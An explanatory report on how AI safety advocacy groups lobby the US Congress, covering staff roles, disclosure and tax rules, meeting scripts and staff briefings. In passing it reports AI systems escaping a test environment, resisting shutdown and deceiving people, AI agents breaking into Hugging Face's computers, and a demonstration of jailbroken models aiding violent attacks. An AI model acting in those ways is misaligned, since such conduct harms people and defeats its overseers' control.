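# How AI safety groups lobby Congress: meetings, staff briefings and fly-in days

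## Who works in a congressional office, and what counts as lobbying it?

Since 2023, a handful of small advocacy organisations have visited offices in the United States Congress to warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and to ask for laws to prevent it. By a catastrophe they mean mass death or irreversible harm to society, up to human extinction. They describe several possible causes, including AI-assisted bioweapons and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Most of the work is ordinary lobbying: half-hour meetings with aides, panels for congressional staff, and days when volunteers travel to Washington to visit the offices of their own senators and representatives.

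### The groups and their requests

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a research charity in San Francisco. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, works for policies that keep the US ahead in AI and protect it against AI-related threats to national security. *Action Fund Policy Priorities* includes a request for more federal investment in American chip manufacturing.

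The Center for AI Policy, which four volunteers launched in June 2023, asked Congress for much more intrusive regulation, including compulsory outside audits of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and a small federal office that could block a release if an audit fell short. By 2025, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, was warning that it would have to close within 30 days unless it received new funding.

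PauseAI US wants frontier AI development to stop until it is safe to proceed. It describes this as "a big ask: Pause AI", using the lobbyists' term for the specific thing a visitor requests of an office. ControlAI, which began in Britain and has briefed US offices since mid-2025, wants a global ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It declines to support measures that it believes leave the risk of extinction in place, including moratoriums on AI data centres.

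Encode makes several demands of Congress. It lists among its wins a provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that launching a nuclear weapon must always require positive human action by the President. It also runs a coalition against attempts in Congress to block state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, co-founded by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, has also opposed blocking state laws and has pressed Congress to make federal testing of AI models permanent.

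Groups that describe themselves as working on AI safety can make very different requests. An aide could hear from one that America needs more chip factories, and the next day hear from another that the whole world should stop building the most advanced AI systems.

### Inside the office

Each senator and representative (a "member") runs a personal office and decides how to staff it, but the staff ranks are much the same in every office. *Congressional Staff* (2025), a study by Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, reconstructs those ranks from 1,377 job advertisements.

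The chief of staff is the member's most senior aide and, in a House office, supervises up to 18 full-time employees between Washington and the home district. The chief of staff usually also judges how a proposal will be received politically, according to *Congressional Staff*, the Gerontological Society of America's guide for its visiting advocates. The legislative director ranks next, runs the policy work and briefs the member on it. In the Senate, the director can manage 12 to 18 legislative staff. In the House, the director often handles several subjects personally as well.

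A visitor should expect to meet a legislative assistant. Each assistant covers from one to nine subjects, drafting bills and amendments, writing memos and floor statements, and meeting constituency and advocacy groups. Job advertisements typically require no more than two years of relevant experience in Congress, so the aide who handles AI may well handle several unrelated subjects and may be fairly new to all of them. Legislative correspondents, who are generally in their first job on Capitol Hill, answer the mail and also meet interest groups. Interns and fellows rank below them. The fellows are often mid-career specialists on temporary placements paid for by an outside organization.

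Rank is only a rough guide to influence. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between Orpheus and hath on the web forum LessWrong, Orpheus gives the same order of seniority but adds that an intern can matter a good deal if the member or the legislative director trusts the intern as the subject expert.

Each committee has its own staff, who work only on the bills and agencies in that committee's field, such as science or the armed services. *Capitol Hill staff 101*, a guide from the American Academy of Family Physicians, matches a personal office's chief of staff to a committee's staff director and its legislative director to the deputy staff director, while committee investigators have no counterpart in a personal office. The distinction matters to lobbyists because a personal office can put its member's name on a bill, whereas committee staff help decide whether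 the bill gets a hearing and how it is worded when it leaves the committee.

Visitors see aides because members have almost no free time. WWF's *What to Expect When Meeting*, a guide from the wildlife charity, gives a sample schedule for a member's day. The member sees the head of the district's largest employer at 9:45, goes to a committee hearing at 10:00, slips out at 10:15 to meet a timber lobbyist, returns at 10:30 to ask two questions, and leaves five minutes later for a press conference on the other side of the Capitol. At lunch, the member eats a hot dog while telephoning campaign contributors. The schedule is illustrative, but the AI groups' experience fits it. Orpheus, who was then working on AI governance projects at CAIS, held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Most were with legislative assistants and correspondents, and a few were with legislative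 directors. Aides introduced Orpheus to two members.

A visiting group is more likely to get a meeting if it includes a constituent. *Report Outlines Constituent Meeting Do’s and Don’ts* (Roll Call, 2014) quotes a House scheduler who wrote, "Constituents from our district take top priority over any other type of request." The scheduler was answering a survey of staff conducted between 2010 and 2013 by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices. This is one anonymous response from more than a decade ago, but the priority makes sense because members depend on constituents' votes, and it is the main reason AI safety groups recruit volunteers from many districts.

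A meeting's value as evidence also depends on which aide the visitor sees. Green-Lowe concedes that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior correspondent, because offices find it easier to humour visitors than to offend them. As stronger evidence, he cites repeated meetings with legislative directors and committee counsels, and the times they approached his group for advice.

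### What the disclosure law counts

A public record of this activity exists only because of the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The act, as reproduced on the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page, defines a lobbying contact as a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about the formulation, modification or adoption of federal legislation. The definition also covers communications about legislative proposals not yet introduced, regulations, nominations subject to Senate confirmation, and the government's policies and positions generally. An organisation that lobbies through its own employees counts as its own client.

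The term "covered official" includes everyone who works for a member or a committee, so talking to a legislative correspondent counts as lobbying whenever saying the same thing to a senator would.

The definition of a lobbying contact has nineteen exceptions. They include a bare request for a meeting, testimony to a committee, and an article or speech available to the public. A written answer to an official's request for specific information is also exempt, which is useful to groups that tend to get questions from aides after a meeting.

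Making a lobbying contact does not by itself oblige anyone to register. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid for the work, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. Lobbying activities include both the contacts and the preparation and research behind them. Since 1 January 2025, an organisation with its own lobbyist has had to register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. The threshold for an outside lobbying firm is $3,500 in income from the client. Officials adjust both figures for inflation every four years. Once an organisation meets the conditions, it has 45 days to register.

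A person must meet all the conditions to count as a lobbyist. The guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying and talks to officials, and the other spends 25 percent but talks to no officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays.

Small groups can also fall below the money test. Suppose an organisation's one employee earns $80,000 a year and spends half the working week on Congress, which comes to $10,000 of salary a quarter. If overheads and other lobbying costs stay below $6,000 a quarter, the organisation can hold meetings all year without appearing in the register.

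The Act does not treat unpaid volunteers as employees, so a student who spends a day asking offices to support a bill, without pay, is not a lobbyist. If the group organising the trip has registered, however, its reported expenses should include the cost of the trip, and the guidance specifically mentions "fly-ins".

Registered organisations file a report every quarter, on a form called the LD-2. It shows:

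- total lobbying spending, as a good-faith estimate to the nearest $10,000 (or a ticked box if the total is under $5,000)
- the issues, with bill numbers where there are any
- whether the lobbyists contacted the House, the Senate or particular federal agencies
- the lobbyists' names and, when they first appear, any covered government posts they held in the previous 20 years.

A lobbying disclosure report does not show how many meetings took place, which offices the lobbyists visited, or whether they spoke to a member or an intern. It also does not name employees who do some lobbying but do not meet the definition of a lobbyist, although their time counts towards the spending total.

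ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* shows how little lobbying disclosures can reveal. It collects the filings of an outside firm that the Center hired. It names the lobbyists and notes that one of them had been chief of staff to two Republican congressmen. The body lobbied is listed as "U.S. House of Representatives", and the registration gives the subject as "Issues related to artificial intelligence and technology." These entries don't show how many meetings the firm held, so a published meeting count has to come from the group that held the meetings.

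Even groups that do identical work in Washington could report different spending, because a charity may report the total it calculates under tax law instead of the one under the disclosure act. The tax definition includes lobbying of state legislatures and appeals to the general public, which the disclosure act leaves out. A charity that chooses this method is not allowed to subtract those costs.

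### Charities, advocacy groups and the line between teaching and lobbying

US tax law has its own definition of lobbying, which matters mainly to charities, meaning organisations under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, such as PauseAI US. According to the IRS, the federal tax authority, a charity may do some lobbying but risks its tax exemption if lobbying becomes a substantial part of its activities. It may also hold educational meetings and distribute educational material on public policy without this counting as lobbying.

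To decide whether a charity's lobbying is "substantial", the IRS by default looks at all the circumstances, including the money spent and the time that paid staff and volunteers devote. Volunteers' time can therefore count against a charity, even though the disclosure act doesn't cover it. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out a formula that most charities can use instead of this vague standard. A charity that spends $500,000 a year on its mission may spend 20 percent of that, or $100,000, on lobbying. The permitted share shrinks as budgets grow. The limit is $250,000 for a budget of $2 million, and it stays at $1 million for budgets above $17 million. A charity that exceeds its limit in one year pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and one that persistently overspends across a four-year period can lose its exemption.

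A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, has no such ceiling, and the IRS allows it to make lobbying its sole or primary activity. The CAIS Action Fund has this status, and so did the Center for AI Policy. The lack of a ceiling is why a research charity that wants to lobby heavily tends to set up a sister organisation to do it.

For charities that use the formula, a communication with a legislator or an aide is direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it, according to the eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*. A charity can discuss a broad problem without lobbying, even when Congress is considering bills on the subject, as long as it doesn't address the merits of any particular proposal.

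Two employees of an AI safety charity might meet for thirty minutes with the legislative assistant who covers technology. They explain how companies train frontier models, describe the evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, answer questions and leave a two-page summary. They neither mention nor propose a bill. For tax purposes, this is education. In a similar example in the regulation, an organisation gives a state legislator a paper on the state's environmental problems. The paper expresses no view on any legislation, so it is not lobbying.

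Now suppose the talk is the same, except that at the end one of the visitors says, "We hope your boss will cosponsor the audit bill." The meeting is now direct lobbying, and the charity has to count its cost against the annual limit. If the group were a 501(c)(4), it would have no such limit.

Leaving out the bill's name would not stop the request from counting as lobbying. "Specific legislation" includes a specific proposal that the organisation supports, even if nobody has introduced it, so asking the aide to back compulsory audits like those in the charity's own draft would also count.

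The disclosure act is stricter than tax law about the first version of the meeting. A plain account of how the technology works is probably not a lobbying contact. But if the visitors hold the meeting to prepare for a request next month, the time they spend on it is a lobbying activity and counts towards the 20 percent test and the spending total. The classification depends on the visitors' intent, which outsiders cannot see in a filing.

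Conversely, testimony that a charity volunteers to a congressional committee against a pending bill is direct lobbying for tax purposes but not a lobbying contact under the disclosure act.

A separate rule covers treaties, which are among the most ambitious requests. *reflections on pausecon 2026*, an attendee's account of a PauseAI conference, describes treaty advocacy as part of the movement's strategy. Under the tax regulation, a treaty becomes "legislation" only when the President's representative begins negotiating it with other countries. Before then, a charity that urges a senator's aide to favour an international pause is, on a natural reading, discussing policy rather than lobbying. But asking the aide to have the senator cosponsor a resolution calling for that treaty is lobbying, because resolutions count as legislation.

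## What happens when an AI safety group meets a congressional office?

A meeting usually begins with a form on the member's website. In PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, Felix De Simone, the group's organising director, advises first-time lobbyists to look up their representative and two senators, fill in the meeting request form, and email or phone if there isn't one. PauseAI recommends allowing four to six weeks between the request and the meeting, and phoning the office if there is no answer after two weeks.

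The wait for a meeting can be much shorter. The founder of the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, which started in February 2026, reports in *you should start a local org to lobby your representatives* (2026) that offices can often see a visitor within a week, although one local office still hadn't replied. This is one person's experience, mostly of a single House office. The founder had expected to need fifteen member organisations to be taken seriously, but a much smaller coalition, which included the local League of Women Voters and the musicians' union, was credible enough.

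Professional advocates tend to write directly to the aide. Orpheus and hath recount that in 2023 Orpheus got most meetings from one short mass email to technology aides, but doubted that it would have worked for a less fashionable subject than AI. PauseAI's *email builder* includes advice on making a message personal by reading up on the recipient, saying why the sender cares, and connecting the message to something in the news.

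PauseAI ranks an in-person meeting at the Washington office first, followed by a video call with that office, a visit to the district office, and a video call with the district office. It prefers Washington because aides there handle policy, while district staff mostly help constituents deal with government. PauseAI finds Democratic offices more willing than Republican ones to meet by video. The Pittsburgh founder recommends starting at the district office, because an in-person visit makes a better first impression and the local staff can name the Washington aide who covers AI. That seems the better route for someone who can't easily get to Washington.

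### Homework on the member

Before the meeting, PauseAI wants visitors to find out what the member has said about AI, which AI bills they have sponsored, and which committees they sit on. For the Senate, it lists the committees on Commerce; Homeland Security; and Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Visitors then look for a link between AI and the member's priorities. A member who cares about jobs may want to hear about displaced workers, and one who cares about national security may want to hear about terrorists using AI.

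Leticia García Martínez, who briefs British parliamentarians for ControlAI, warns in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* against changing the message to please one party, because politicians compare notes and will notice. A visitor can choose which true thing to mention first, but someone who talks only about jobs to one office and only about extinction to the next has misled at least one of them about the reason for the visit.

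### The half-hour

PauseAI and Alon Torres have each published a plan for a thirty-minute meeting, and the two plans divide the time differently. Torres's plan, *Meeting Cheat Sheet* (2026), is a private reference card. According to *Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026), the card accompanies a four-page handout for congressional offices, and both draw on material from ControlAI and PauseAI.

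| Minutes | PauseAI | Minutes | *Meeting Cheat Sheet* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Introductions | 0–2 | Thanks and credentials |
| 5–15 | The problem, a personal story and a solution | 2–7 | Who is worried |
| 15–20 | The ask | 7–14 | How AI works and why it is dangerous |
| 20–30 | Questions to the staffer | 14–22 | Solutions |
| | | 22–30 | Discussion and the ask |

During introductions, visitors who are constituents can say so. Aides also introduce themselves, so visitors can learn whether they are talking to the AI specialist or to whichever aide was available.

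PauseAI builds the next part around a story, with a sample visitor who is a parent. The parent says that experts think AI could threaten humanity's survival, describes being frightened for their child, and proposes compulsory outside testing. Torres doesn't include a personal story and leads with the signatories of the CAIS extinction statement. García Martínez explains the reasoning in an earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). Listeners ask for proof when an unknown advocate says that AI could cause human extinction, but if the advocate hands them a list of Nobel laureates and AI company chiefs who have said it, they want to know what is worrying those people.

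The group then explains how AI differs from ordinary software, using the slogan "AI is grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they train an AI model on data. Its abilities emerge from that training, so even its developers can't tell how it works by inspecting it or guarantee how it will behave.

The ask should be a question the office can answer yes or no, such as whether the member will cosponsor a particular bill. If there is no bill, PauseAI still recommends a specific request, such as asking the member to raise AI safety with colleagues. It suggests using the last ten minutes of the meeting to find out what else is moving in Congress, what the member thinks about technology policy, and what the member most wants to get done this session.

 

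No one has tested which order works better, but there are two reasons to prefer asking early. Meetings start late or get cut short, so a group that saves its ask for the last few minutes may never get to make it. After a parliamentarian interrupted halfway through to ask what they could do, García Martínez began raising practical steps earlier.

Torres also wrongly presents some of the cheat sheet's tips as lessons from more than 140 "congressional briefings", including the claim that one in three listeners took a public stance. García Martínez gave those briefings in Britain. Of the 140, 126 were with parliamentarians and only 14 with staff alone. The one-in-three figure comes from the earlier post, which covered the first 70 or so lawmakers. It is little guide to a half-hour with a legislative assistant in Washington, who can't take a public stance on anyone's behalf.

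The aide normally commits to nothing. PauseAI tells visitors to expect a reply along the lines of "I can't speak for the Congressman". The aide has to take the request to the legislative director or the member, who will want to know about the politics as well as the policy. If the request is specific, the aide at least has something to pass on, and the visitor can ask about it later.

### Objections and rehearsed answers

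Torres lists eleven objections, each with a short reply. The first is that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Torres replies that the people building AI are among those giving the warning, and that nuclear fission went from a laboratory curiosity to Hiroshima in under seven years. The first argument helps because it shows that serious people hold the view, but it doesn't show that they are right. The fission example is hand-picked, since plenty of technologies have taken far longer than their inventors expected. An aide who presses the objection needs evidence about AI itself, such as the case in Torres's handout of an Anthropic model that escaped a secured environment during safety testing.

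Citing company chiefs first invites another objection, that they are hyping their products. Torres answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak out and that employees gave up millions of dollars to do the same. This answers the objection well for Hinton and those employees. Torres also argues that a company seeking investment would play the risks down, but this argument is much weaker, because calling a product dangerously powerful can also impress investors.

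A visitor should drop Torres's reply to "experts disagree," which is that experts differ only on how soon catastrophe might come and how likely it is, with 10 percent as the lowest estimate. Some experts put the risk far below that. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has dismissed the extinction argument for years.

Objections about China are harder to answer because they come in two forms. An aide may think that American rules would let China overtake the US, or that China would never keep an agreement. Green-Lowe answers the first by arguing that the Center for AI Policy's proposals would widen the American lead, because better security at data centres would slow the leak of technology to China. Green-Lowe also argues that China is unlikely to be so close behind that three extra weeks of testing would decide the race. This answers the objection directly,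 but the three weeks are an assumption, and the argument only works for a modest request such as audits.

Groups that want a halt must answer the second form. They usually reply that everyone loses if anyone builds a superintelligence that nobody can control. That will persuade an aide who already believes control is the problem, but one who expects America to control its own systems will still want America to get there first. Torres also cites the START nuclear treaties and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which show that rivals can make deals but not that they could check this one. PauseAI US has a more relevant argument. According to *reflections on pausecon 2026*, the group says that advanced chips come from a fragile supply chain with few suppliers, which inspectors could monitor. Connor Leahy, a guest speaker at the group's conference, described an aide who asked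 whether the visitors were "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy agreed that a pause by America alone would be foolish and proposed negotiating as in the Cold War, which reportedly made the aide stop and think.

Torres answers the complaint that regulation stifles innovation by saying that the rules would cover only the most powerful systems, and that safety standards made people willing to take medicines and board aircraft. This is a reasonable defense of a testing bill, though it leaves out what the tests would cost, which the Center had a policy analyst with an economics degree to help estimate. The comparison fails for Torres's own main request, a prohibition on superintelligence, because aviation standards let people build aircraft, while a prohibition would stop companies from building superintelligence at all.

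### What staff want from a visitor

Congressional offices want something short. Orpheus helped write a paper of more than twenty pages in 2023, wished it had been much shorter, and switched to a printed one-pager halfway through the meetings. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024, recommends a one-page policy brief, ideally delivered in person (*What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, 2026). PauseAI suggests two pages.

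Torres's leave-behind, *AI Safety Briefing* (2026), is four dense pages long. The first page lists the signatories, quotations from company chiefs and polls. The second covers the growth of AI capabilities, and the third covers cases of AI systems deceiving people or resisting shutdown. The fourth has the requests, which are for the office to seek a classified briefing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and a policy briefing from ControlAI, direct the defence and homeland security departments to treat superintelligence as a threat, and support a treaty prohibiting it. An aide could arrange the ControlAI briefing that week, but no single office can direct a department or make a treaty. The handout also names no bill for the member to cosponsor.

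Many of the aides Orpheus met also wanted to see draft legislation, even a brief version. To write a draft, the visitor has to decide who would have to do what and which agency would enforce it, and the office then has something to edit. The Center published a full model bill in April 2024 and revised it a year later to rely more on private auditors, an approach it hoped Republicans would prefer. Volunteers can bring the number of an existing bill instead.

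Green-Lowe reports that most offices want to back only bills with a good chance of passing, so one of the most common questions in the Center's meetings was "What does group X think about your policy?" To answer, the Center kept in touch with AI companies, open-source developers, academics and copyright holders such as the record industry, including those that disagreed with its views. A lack of endorsements can hurt even an uncontroversial bill. The Center was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. Green-Lowe thinks offices take such silence to mean that experts don't consider the risk important.

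Some members want evidence of support from their constituents. The first aide the Pittsburgh founder met was already worried about extinction and had been urging the member to take it more seriously. The member kept replying that he needed to see that his constituents considered it a top priority.

### Following up

PauseAI advises thanking the office and reminding it of the request right after the meeting, writing again two weeks later with any further information, and asking for another meeting after four weeks or more. The Pittsburgh founder also sends news to the office. Sending coverage and analysis of an AI incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, led to a longer meeting with the legislative assistant for AI. The relationship has continued, but the member has not yet made a public statement.

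In 2025 Green-Lowe wrote that the Center held half-hour meetings about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. It used them to introduce aides to technical experts, companies that supported safety rules, and constituents who shared its concerns. Each introduction gives an aide something a lobbyist alone can't: a specialist's answers, evidence that industry is not united in opposition, or contact with a voter. "Most of the people" must mean a fairly small group, because the Center counted 406 congressional meetings in just under two years, or a little over fifty a quarter, and Congress has 535 voting members.

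### An example: a senator on the Commerce Committee

Suppose a nurse and a computer science teacher want to discuss a real bill with their senator, a Democrat on the Commerce Committee who cares about rural hospitals. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a programme for evaluating advanced AI. Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives the penalty for violations as at least $1 million a day. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went to the Commerce Committee. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) says that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026, and that the AI industry's opposition may stop the bill. By June, none of the committee's other 27 members had cosponsored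 it.

If the pair send their request on 7 December 2026, PauseAI's figure of four to six weeks would put the meeting between 4 and 18 January 2027. The bill will have lapsed by then, because unfinished bills expire when the outgoing Congress ends at the start of January, so they should ask about a new version. The timing is otherwise good. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes Senate Democrats debating how to set limits on AI early in the next Congress.

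Their homework should include Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set standards for frontier models, with continuous testing and independent audits. Ted Cruz, its Republican chair in 2026, has spoken of a role for "independent judges" and wants a federal standard that deals with the patchwork of state laws. The aide will probably ask how the Hawley–Blumenthal bill fits with either position. On 14 January, the nurse might open like this:

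> "Thank you for seeing us. I'm a nurse at a county hospital in the senator's state, and Daniel teaches computer science nearby. Two years ago a cyberattack shut down our records and we worked on paper for nine days. AI systems can now find software flaws that attackers use, and many of the scientists who built the field think later systems could escape human control. We'd like someone outside the companies to test the most powerful systems."

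Daniel takes the technical questions. A quarter of an hour in, the nurse makes the ask:

> "If Senators Hawley and Blumenthal bring back their AI Risk Evaluation Act, will the senator cosponsor it from the day it's introduced?"

The aide promises to raise it with the legislative director, and asks whether the bill would compete with Cantwell's plan. The visitors don't know, say so, and offer to find out. They use the remaining time to ask what the senator thinks of Cantwell's plan and which other offices are working on AI. They leave one page and send a thank-you email that afternoon. On 28 January they write again:

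> "Thank you for meeting us on 14 January. You asked how the AI Risk Evaluation Act would fit with Senator Cantwell's framework. The main difference is that the Act puts the Energy Department in charge of testing, while the framework has NIST set the standards. I've attached a half-page comparison and a list of groups for and against the Act. Has the senator considered cosponsoring a new version? Daniel knows a researcher who tests AI systems and could join us for a short call."

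If the aide says the senator prefers Cantwell's approach, the visitors can return in February to ask for mandatory testing in Cantwell's bill instead.

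## How do the groups teach staff about the risks of advanced AI?

To hold a staff briefing, a group books a room on Capitol Hill and invites aides from many offices to hear a panel or try a demonstration. Unlike an ordinary meeting, the briefing doesn't end with a request, so aides can leave without promising anything. For a small organisation that wants Congress to pass a law, this can seem like an indirect use of money.

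Varun Krovi, then head of government relations at the CAIS Action Fund, defended the approach in *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, a 2024 Associated Press report published by ABC News. Krovi said that teaching strengthens a lobbyist's relationship with an office because nobody there has to take a side on a particular bill. The lobbyist offers to answer technical questions instead, which gives the office a reason to listen. The Action Fund can lobby without a fixed limit, so Krovi was defending teaching as an effective method, not as a way to stay within tax limits on lobbying.

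A briefing can also reach people who would turn down a meeting. An aide who handles schools or copyright has no obvious reason to spend half an hour on human extinction and would probably pass a meeting request to a colleague, but might well attend a panel on AI in the classroom.

### Does teaching build trust?

Other lobbyists act as if Krovi is right. Craig Albright is the top lobbyist at the Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. He called educating Congress "the primary thing that we do" and said the industry was "pushing on an open door". Lawmakers and lobbyists also told the AP that the industry's campaign had succeeded, citing the lack of progress on any bill to regulate AI.

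That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Most bills fail, so a lobby that wants Congress to do nothing will usually get its way whether or not anyone trusts it. A safety group needs Congress to act, so it eventually has to ask for a cosponsor or a vote, and nothing in Krovi's account shows that the goodwill lasts after that.

The groups also have to compete for trust. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, nearly three times as many as in 2022, according to ABC News. Large companies and trade associations were behind much of the growth. They had more people to teach staff than the safety groups did, which may have helped them win more trust. Most of their lobbyists wanted to convince Washington that fears about AI were overblown and that America shouldn't copy the European Union's new AI law. Academics complained that members listened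 more readily to famous companies than to impartial experts. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, said it was like trying to explain something to someone "in the front row of a heavy metal concert".

AI companies no longer all give congressional staff the same message. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September 2026 urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". On the same day, its head of global affairs wrote that the company was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements. When a safety group briefs staff now, OpenAI may already have told those staff some of the same things.

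Krovi's claim is plausible, but the people who make it lobby for a living. The best sign of trust would be offices coming back with their own questions. Green-Lowe says offices did this with the Center for AI Policy, but he doesn't say which of them had attended its briefings and which had only taken meetings.

### Panels on subjects staff already followed

The Center for AI Policy lists six briefings for congressional staff between January 2024 and March 2025. The first was on the executive order on AI, and the rest were on elections, privacy, education, music and cybersecurity. The Center also held a webinar on autonomous weapons in July 2024. Aides could talk to its staff at happy hours, which are not on its list of events.

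The Center said it aimed to teach members and staff about the catastrophic risks of AI and how quickly they could arrive. It said it chose its subjects because music, energy, agriculture and many others all touch on AI and "shed light on how and why to manage AI's risks".

For its education briefing in September 2024, the Center brought together an award-winning teacher, a director of an education technology start-up, a think tank researcher, and the AI policy manager of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group. The panel suited aides who work on schools. It also put the Center in a room with an industry body whose opinion congressional offices would want before they backed a bill.

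The drawback is that the audience may hear little about catastrophe. The Center advertised the music briefing as a discussion of innovation, intellectual property and the workforce, and the education briefing as one about promises, pitfalls and policy strategies. An aide could have attended either without learning that the hosts were worried about human extinction. Cybersecurity fits the groups' concerns much better, because an AI system that can break into computers is one of the dangers they describe, and the March 2025 panel covered both attack and defence.

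A panel on music may still have been useful if it led to a later conversation about frontier AI. To find out whether it did, the Center would have needed to record which aides came, which of them had previously turned down a meeting, and which agreed to one afterwards. Its event list includes dates and topics but no attendance figures.

The Center also tried a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imaginary emergency and decide what they would do. Directors of 911 call centres practised responding to deepfakes (convincing fake audio or video) and other threats created with AI. The directors would have to deal with such an emergency themselves, and they could tell a congressional office what they lacked in practice.

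### The exhibition in the Rayburn building

Advocates who warn congressional staff of an AI catastrophe are often told that it sounds like science fiction. In a meeting, they can respond only with arguments and the names of well-known people who share their concern, but a demonstration lets staff watch an AI system do something alarming.

On 24 February 2025, the Center for AI Policy hosted interactive exhibits by research groups from 14 universities in the Rayburn House Office Building. According to its press release, *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*, visitors tried AI tools that designed new viruses, made fake audio recordings and misrepresented drone deployments. The researchers were there to answer questions.

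The Center's events page gives a more dramatic account, in which AI designs bioweapons, seizes control of armed drones and controls humanoid robots. Seizing control of drones is very different from misrepresenting where they are, and the Center doesn't explain the difference between the two accounts. To turn a virus design into a working pathogen, somebody would also have to make the virus and find out whether it infected anyone. An aide who saw the exhibit would have needed to ask how much of that work the AI had done.

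Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois, attended, and the press release says "many Congressional staffers" did too. It doesn't give the number of staffers or name any other member of Congress.

At the time of the event, the Center said it was confident that the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass legislation. Foster later helped lead a push for a House select committee on AI, which LaCasse describes as having the power to issue subpoenas. But in September 2026 Foster explained this by saying that voters at home kept raising AI as one of their top concerns. A member who attends an exhibition about AI dangers is also likely to have been interested in the subject already.

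Better evidence that demonstrations can make an impression comes from a different event. In April 2026 members of the House Homeland Security Committee watched a presentation on "jailbroken" models, which have been manipulated into ignoring their safety restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* says the presenters showed how such tools could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Afterwards August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and said that AI needed guardrails. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, was struck by how much of it was available off the shelf, and said "Congress is light years behind".

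These reactions come from named Republicans who spoke to reporters straight afterwards, so they are much more informative than a host's press release. But they are reactions to misuse. The Republicans, and most of the visitors to Rayburn, watched what a person could do with a compliant machine. Loss of control is harder to demonstrate in a committee room. An aide can come away convinced that criminals will use AI and still think that a future system escaping human direction is fantasy. Concern about criminal use leads naturally to better safeguards on today's products, but not by itself to a pause or a ban on superintelligence.

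### The Sanders briefing

On 29 April 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, held a public discussion with Tegmark and Chinese and American computer scientists. Sanders complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the danger from AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. All four panellists agreed that warnings such as Hinton's, which put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, were not overstated. Tegmark put the chance higher.

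Two events in the summer gave Sanders a more receptive audience. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's computers. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote a widely read post saying that neither company took the dangers seriously.

Sanders, who had proposed legislation to pause AI development, wrote to fellow senators inviting them to an hour-long private briefing on 16 September. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, names three speakers. They were Hinton, the best known; Tegmark, representing the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that campaigns on AI risk; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Cotra's inclusion matters because the break-in was something AI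 agents had actually done, whereas the exhibitors at Rayburn had no such example of loss of control to describe.

The briefing went ahead. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) describes it as bipartisan and reports Tegmark's view that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. Hinton attended and warned on the way out that perhaps a year remained to set limits, according to *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (Fourlis, 2026), an article in HuffPost's Greek edition. It is harder to establish how many senators came, which ones, and whether they stayed for the hour. Tegmark's optimism isn't neutral evidence of how the audience took the briefing, because he was an invited speaker and has campaigned on the subject for years.

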